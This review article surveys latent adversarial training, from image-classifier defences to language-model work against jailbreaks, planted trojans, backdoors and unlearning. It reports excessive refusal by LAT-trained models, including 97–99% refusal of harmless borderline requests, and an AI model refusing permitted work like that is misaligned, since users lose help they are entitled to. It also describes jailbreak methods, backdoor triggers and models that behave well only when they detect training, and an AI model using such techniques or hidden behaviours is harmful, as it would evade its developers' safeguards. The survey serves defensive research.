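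In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) use the middle layers without choosing target activations in advance. They attach a small classifier to each block of layers and train it to predict the image's label from that block's activations, leaving the original network unchanged. They run a version of PGD on the pixels with a loss that combines the scores of one of these classifiers with the network's final scores. Because the attack changes only the image, it reaches only activations that an image can produce.

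Whenever the added classifier is already wrong, its term is dropped from the loss to focus the attack on the final output. The attack also uses several improvements from earlier attacks, including a shrinking step size and a separate attempt to produce each wrong label. The most useful block was usually the second to last, much deeper than the layers that worked well for Latent Attack.

LAFEAT was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on all 20 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested, but the difference was tiny on those with well-established robustness. Engstrom's network had an accuracy of 49.21% under AutoAttack and 49.11% under LAFEAT, and the early-stopped network had 53.42% and 53.34%. A version of LAFEAT that needed much more computation lowered each by only another 0.02 points. The differences were larger for defences that AutoAttack had already largely broken, with accuracy falling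 from 13.42% to 11.16% on one and from 1.35% to 0.22% on another.

LAFEAT had a clearer advantage in speed. On the four defences where the paper compared convergence, LAFEAT often needed far fewer steps than Auto-PGD to find the same number of adversarial examples. In the worst case, it takes 6,000 passes through the network per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack.

Yu and colleagues cited Kumari and colleagues' work but did not test the LAT network, so it is unknown whether LAT protects against this kind of attack. They did test a related defence by training two networks against seven-step PGD and, in one of them, also training classifiers on the middle blocks to label the attacked images correctly. This raised clean accuracy from 79.56% to 83.53%, but accuracy under LAFEAT rose only from 41.05% to 41.26%. The experiment did not test LAT directly, because its adversary changed only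 pixels.

### Single-step latent training

Park and Lee used latent perturbations to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. LAT is a poor starting point for this because, as they pointed out, it requires a network already trained with multi-step PGD. Training with single-step FGSM is much faster but can fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within one epoch (a pass over the training data), the network may lose almost all its resistance to PGD while still resisting FGSM. This differs from the slower decline that Rice and colleagues described. In Park and Lee's CIFAR-10 runs, FGSM training ended with 0.01% accuracy under PGD.

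Their method, single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), perturbs the image and two of the middle layers at once. Computing the gradient at the pixels already involves computing it at every layer on the way, so the latent perturbations cost almost nothing extra. At each chosen layer k, the method moves every activation by a fixed amount $\eta_k$ in the direction of its gradient's sign:

$$\delta_k(x) = \eta_k \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{h_k(x)} L\right)$$

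SLAT then passes the image through the network again with all the perturbations in place and updates the weights. It uses the same perturbation formula as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' layerwise method, but with gradients from the current batch instead of those left over from the previous one.

For small perturbations, this is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{latent} = \sum_{k} \eta_k \, \|\nabla_{h_k(x)} L\|_1$$

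The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. If a layer has two activations with gradients 0.5 and −0.2, and $\eta_k$ is 0.1, the method raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The loss grows by about 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, which is 0.1 times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. Training to keep the perturbed loss low therefore also keeps the gradients small.

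Park and Lee argued that small gradients make the loss closer to linear around each image, which FGSM's single step relies on. Their derivation uses a rough approximation of the loss's curvature, but their measurements agree with its conclusion. Training with SLAT produced smaller gradients at the perturbed layers than the other methods they measured, and the loss rose almost linearly in the adversarial direction.

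The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with the same architecture throughout. "Free" training is the method of Shafahi and colleagues.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 84.86 | 48.65 | 383.2 |
| "Free" training | 76.57 | 41.02 | 119.4 |
| FGSM | 87.42 | 0.00 | 100.5 |
| SLAT | 85.91 | 44.62 | 104.6 |

SLAT took about as long as FGSM and just over a quarter as long as PGD training, but was four points less robust than PGD training. On CIFAR-100, SLAT scored 23.02% and PGD training scored 26.00%. SLAT worked less well when Park and Lee added a random starting point to the FGSM step, but the latent perturbations still prevented the collapse. Accuracy under PGD was 44.95% with them and 3.90% without them.

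The choice of layers mattered far more than it had for LAT. Park and Lee's main version perturbed the image and the activations at the end of each of the first two groups of layers. When they perturbed the image and only the last two groups, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0%, though clean accuracy was still 84.60%. Perturbing all four groups gave 43.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy down to 81.41%.

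This looks like the opposite of Kumari and colleagues' result, in which deeper layers worked better up to a point, but the two methods protect the early layers differently. LAT started with a robust network and kept a full PGD attack on the pixels, which protected the early layers separately. In SLAT, the latent perturbations have to make up for the weakness of FGSM. Park and Lee suggested that the loss needs to be close to linear from the early layers onwards, because the sub-network that starts there contains all the later ones. Perturbing only the later layers would still let the early layers make the loss nonlinear. They offered this as a conjecture and left the theory to later work.

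### Where CIFAR-10 robustness stands now

Other methods have since scored well above LAT's 49.12%. Adversarial weight perturbation (2020), for example, trains against small changes to the network's weights as well as to the pixels. With the same architecture as the LAT network and no extra data, it reached 56.17%, according to the model list in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*.

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of AutoAttack's, was 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues achieved it in 2024 by adversarially training a much larger network, Wide ResNet-94-16, on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A modified version of the same network, MeanSparse, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second because an attack adapted to the modification reduced its score to 73.10%.

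## Latent adversarial training in language models, 2024 to 2026

Researchers began applying latent adversarial training to large language models in 2024. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wanted models to resist failures that nobody had found yet, whereas Kumari and colleagues had wanted classifiers to resist pixel changes up to a fixed size. Casper and colleagues kept the split network and the PGD adversary at a middle layer, and cited the 2019 paper as one of several precedents.

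Latent attacks also have a practical advantage in language models. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace a token but can't change it slightly, as they could a pixel, so PGD doesn't work directly on text. PGD does work on activations and on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model. Casper and colleagues therefore perturbed the embeddings in their text experiments as a substitute for ordinary adversarial training.

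### Why unreachable activations might be useful

Casper and colleagues were concerned about failures that developers do not test for and that appear after release, such as jailbreaks and trojans. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Trojans, or backdoors, are hidden behaviours that someone plants by tampering with the training data, and they appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues did not assume that a real attacker could change a model's activations.

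Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains a certain 30-character password. A search over prompts would have to guess the password, and near misses might not help narrow the search. But the model's middle layers must somehow represent the password's presence. An adversary that changes activations may be able to produce that signal directly, and the developer can then train the later layers to produce good behavior despite it, without needing to learn the password.

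Some of the activations that this adversary finds will correspond to no real input. In the invented network discussed earlier, this made the repair useless. Casper and colleagues saw an advantage in such activations, because an adversary that can use them has an easier search and may expose failures that a search over inputs would miss. But some of the training may be wasted on situations that never arise. The method can also fail, because the adversary searches only near the activations of its training examples, and a trigger may produce activations far from these.

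A similar idea developed separately in writing on AI alignment. In September 2019, four months after the first version of Kumari and colleagues' paper, Evan Hubinger published *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post based on research at OpenAI with guidance from Paul Christiano. Hubinger was worried about models that perform well in training but behave unacceptably on some input after deployment. For instance, a model might behave well only because it detects that it is in training. Christiano had proposed an adversary that searches for such inputs, then relaxed the task so that the adversary could find a "pseudo-input" instead of a complete, real input. Casper and colleagues thank Hubinger and Christiano, as well as Adam Jermyn, who wrote a post on latent adversarial training in 2022.

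### Tests on trojans and unseen attacks

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in several models, then fine-tuned them on clean data in three ways: with AT on the input or embeddings, with LAT, and with random noise at the latent layer. They tried several budgets for each method and saved the model at several points in training. They then compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers for clean performance and robustness. A model is on the frontier if no other model does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A larger area under the frontier means the method offers better combinations of the two.

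For images, they planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, four triggered by small patches and four by natural features of the pictures. They tested the fine-tuned networks on these trojans and on 18 types of attack not used in training. LAT improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than AT for both the unseen attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare improvements in area and are not changes in accuracy. AT made most of the saved networks less robust to the unseen attacks than before fine-tuning.

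They attacked a layer that came after all the convolutional blocks and was followed only by an averaging step and one linear layer. Such a late layer had worked badly for Goodfellow and colleagues, but this result suggests that it can be a good choice for resisting unfamiliar attacks.

The gains on text were much smaller. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT improved area by 1.1% more than AT did on attacks written by people, and by 1.0% more on trojans.

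Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in the chat model Llama-2-7B in two experiments that used different datasets. LAT removed the trojans more effectively than AT with one dataset and less effectively with the other. In some runs, all three kinds of fine-tuning strengthened the trojans. This is a serious problem for a method meant to handle unknown failures, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether training weakened or strengthened the trojan.

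### Targeted latent adversarial training

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted adversary, which pushed the model away from the right output and towards anything else. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, including Casper, 2024) used a targeted adversary, which pushes the model towards a specific harmful output. The difference matters more for text than for image labels, because a language model can fail to refuse in many harmless ways, such as writing nonsense.

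For their jailbreak experiments, they collected harmful requests, each with a refusal c and a harmful completion r. In the notation used earlier for the split network, the adversary chooses a perturbation δ that minimises

$$L_{attack} = -\log P(r \mid g_i(h_i(x)+\delta)) - \log\left(1 - P(c \mid g_i(h_i(x)+\delta))\right)$$

The first term rewards the adversary for making the harmful completion more likely, and the second for making the refusal less likely. The model then trains on the same loss with the two completions swapped, while the perturbation stays in place:

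$$L_{defence} = -\log P(c \mid g_i(h_i(x)+\delta)) - \log\left(1 - P(r \mid g_i(h_i(x)+\delta))\right)$$

Suppose that, under attack, the model gives the harmful completion a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.3. The defence loss is −log 0.3 − log 0.4, or about 2.12. If training changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.16.

A model could lower this loss by refusing everything, so Sheshadri and colleagues added a loss computed on harmless requests without any perturbation. For Llama-3-8B, the added loss penalised departures from the model's original predictions.

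The adversary changes the residual stream, the running set of activations that each transformer layer reads and adds to. Like SLAT, it perturbs several layers at once, in this case layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each layer has its own limit on the Euclidean length (L2 norm) of the change. With a limit of 2, for example, the adversary could shift one activation by 2 or four activations by 1 each. It changes activations only at prompt tokens, because the adversary and the model train on different completions.

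The table compares this method with its two predecessors.

| | Kumari and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Adversarially trained image classifier | Image or text model with planted trojans | Chat model trained to refuse harmful requests (jailbreak tests) |
| Layers attacked | One at a time | One | Usually four at once |
| Norm | Maximum; Euclidean as a variant | Lp, a family that includes both | Euclidean, separately for each layer |
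| How ε is set | From the effect of pixel attacks on the activations | By trying several values | By trying several values |
| Adversary's aim | Any wrong label | Any increase in the loss | A specific harmful output |
| Tests | Pixel attacks | Unseen types of attack; trojans | Jailbreaks; backdoors; unlearning |

Neither of the 2024 papers calibrated the budget as Kumari and colleagues did. Both used fixed budgets, so a model could still inflate its activations, a problem Goodfellow and colleagues had encountered. Casper and colleagues also tried a distance measure that accounts for differences in scale between neurons, but it did not clearly change their results.

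### Results on jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B: the original, one with further refusal training, and one that combined refusal training with adversarial training on the embeddings and the latent layers. They used an automatic grader, StrongREJECT, to determine whether each attack had succeeded. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
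|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

The combined method matched or beat refusal training against every attack, but lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, by 2.6 points. The last column also includes embedding attacks, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the latent attacks. On Llama-2-7B, where Sheshadri and colleagues tested embedding attacks separately, adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness.

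Success rates also depended heavily on the grader. With the grader from the HarmBench test suite, PAIR succeeded against the original Llama-3-8B 54.0% of the time instead of 8.9%, although the comparison between methods was similar. These results are for a small model from 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks for the trained version by hand.

Training with a targeted adversary gave much better protection than training with an untargeted one against prefilling and GCG attacks, and about the same or slightly better protection against most others. The untargeted version reduced general performance less.

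The method's clearest advantage was that it needed less computation than R2D2, a strong earlier defence that trains on adversarial text it generates with GCG. On Llama-2-7B, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while the combined method needed nine times as many. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as the combined method.

Targeted LAT also removed backdoors more reliably than Casper and colleagues' untargeted version. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors that made them give harmful answers, and fine-tuned them to prefer harmless ones. They scored the answers with a reward model that gives higher scores to safer text. With the trigger present, one model scored −12.90 before fine-tuning, −8.71 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 2.66 after fine-tuning with LAT. LAT required no knowledge of the triggers, and it raised the score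 by at least four points over ordinary fine-tuning in all four cases with complete results. It lowered MMLU scores by a point or less in nine of ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the other.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours that survive safety training, but they tested it only on backdoors whose effects they roughly knew. Although they did not know the triggers, they had examples of harmful text to use as targets. A developer who doesn't know what a hidden behaviour looks like would have no obvious target to choose.

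Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model. Zephyr-7B scored 62.5% on a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Training it to assign lower probability to relevant documents reduced the score to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%. But much of the knowledge was easy to restore. After repeated training on two examples, the model without LAT scored 63.0% and the one with LAT scored 55.4%. Across the biology and cybersecurity tests, this retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models unlearned without LAT and 59.9% in those unlearned with it.

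### What robustness costs

Later work found larger side effects than the MMLU scores had suggested. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to test models trained with LAT. LAT lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 75.4% to 45.8%, and Llama-2-7B's from 24.4% to 7.7%. It also lowered the share of harmless requests that Llama-2-7B complied with from 78% to 13%. A multiple-choice test like MMLU can miss such damage because it doesn't require the model to write out an answer.

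Their alternative replaces harmful requests with 66 statements about personality. The model learns to agree with 45 desirable statements, such as one about choosing words carefully, and to disagree with 21 undesirable ones, while a latent adversary pushes it towards the opposite answers. On Llama-3-8B this reduced GCG's success rate from 27% to zero and kept the GSM8K score at 73.7%. On Llama-2-7B GCG's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%. A more aggressive setting reduced it to 16%, but also reduced compliance with harmless requests from 78% to 60%.

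Le and colleagues also tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The model trained on personality statements refused 97.3% of these requests, compared with 99.6% for standard LAT. They presented this as better calibration, but a model that refuses nearly all such requests is not well calibrated. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a targeted adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements.

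Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared LAT with a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their method identifies the features that change when a harmful request is placed inside a jailbreak, then shifts them back as the model runs. LAT made three of the four tested models safer than this method did. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, safety was similar, but LAT did more harm to knowledge, instruction-following and fluency combined. The comparison was not equal, because LAT had about twice as much training data. The feature-based method also lets a developer adjust the balance between safety and usefulness after training, whereas LAT fixes it.

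### Cheaper training and random noise

Other researchers have reused the four-layer recipe with few changes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses it to train models not to leak information, with eight PGD steps, a Euclidean budget of 2.0 and only 60 training steps.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that the inner attack's eight PGD steps still take about two-thirds of the computation. They reduced the computation by running the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, and by training only a tiny correction to the activations. They tested this on language models used as classifiers, for example to judge whether film reviews are positive.

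Computation per step fell by 29.6% on average, but by only 16% on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model. On that model, GCG succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% after standard LAT and 97% with no defence. The results also suggest that attacking middle layers during training works better than attacking embeddings. GCG's success rate was lower after LAT than after embedding-space training on all three models. On Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, it was 10% after LAT and 35% after embedding-space training. But LAT updated all the weights, while the embedding method updated less than 1% of them, which may explain some of the difference.

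*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used random noise instead of an optimised attack. Across 12 open models, safety failures were concentrated around certain "fragile layers". Kumari and colleagues had likewise found that some layers of image classifiers were much weaker than others. Gu and colleagues scaled the noise to have the same spread as the activations, which is a large disturbance, although they described the changes as small.

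Training with this noise at the fragile layers reduced the failure rate at the weakest layer from 60% to 28% on one version of Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 35% to 30% on the corresponding Llama-3.1-8B. The test used the same kind of noise as the training, so it is weak evidence of protection against a deliberate attack. In the 2019 experiments, latent noise added no protection against PGD.

### Adversaries without a target

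A targeted adversary is limited because it keeps producing the kind of harmful answer that its examples contain. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that real jailbreaks lead to a wider range of responses, including role-play, computer code and answers in other languages. Their adversary has no target text. It is trained to find many directions in which pushing the activations at an early layer causes large and varied changes at a later one.

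To measure this, they average the later-layer change that each direction causes across a batch of harmful prompts, and put these averages side by side as the columns of a matrix C. The adversary maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

$$\max_{v_1, \dots, v_K} \|C\|_*, \qquad \|v_k\|_2 = 1$$

Here $v_k$ is one of the K directions. Suppose two directions each cause an average change of length 1. The nuclear norm is √2 (about 1.41) if the two changes are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The adversary therefore scores higher when its directions change the model's behaviour in different ways. The model learns to refuse harmful requests under all of these changes and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

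The results for Llama-3-8B show where this helped. The first four rows are average harmfulness scores, and the last is a percentage. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | Original | Targeted LAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 29.79 | 4.54 | 2.15 |
| FewShot | 12.16 | 6.75 | 7.48 |
| Multilingual | 9.97 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| CodeChameleon | 22.34 | 19.24 | 8.32 |
| Harmless borderline requests refused | 9.97 | 38.44 | 19.52 |

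Targeted LAT gave little protection against CodeChameleon, an attack that uses computer code, while the target-free version gave much more. The same was true on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The target-free model also refused about half as many harmless borderline requests as the targeted one, though still twice as many as the original model. Chen and colleagues' training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from the same benchmark as this test, none of which appeared in the test. If the other methods did not use such prompts, that may explain some of the difference.

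Another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B supports their explanation. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with a single targeted direction. This suggests that variety among the attacks matters more than their number.
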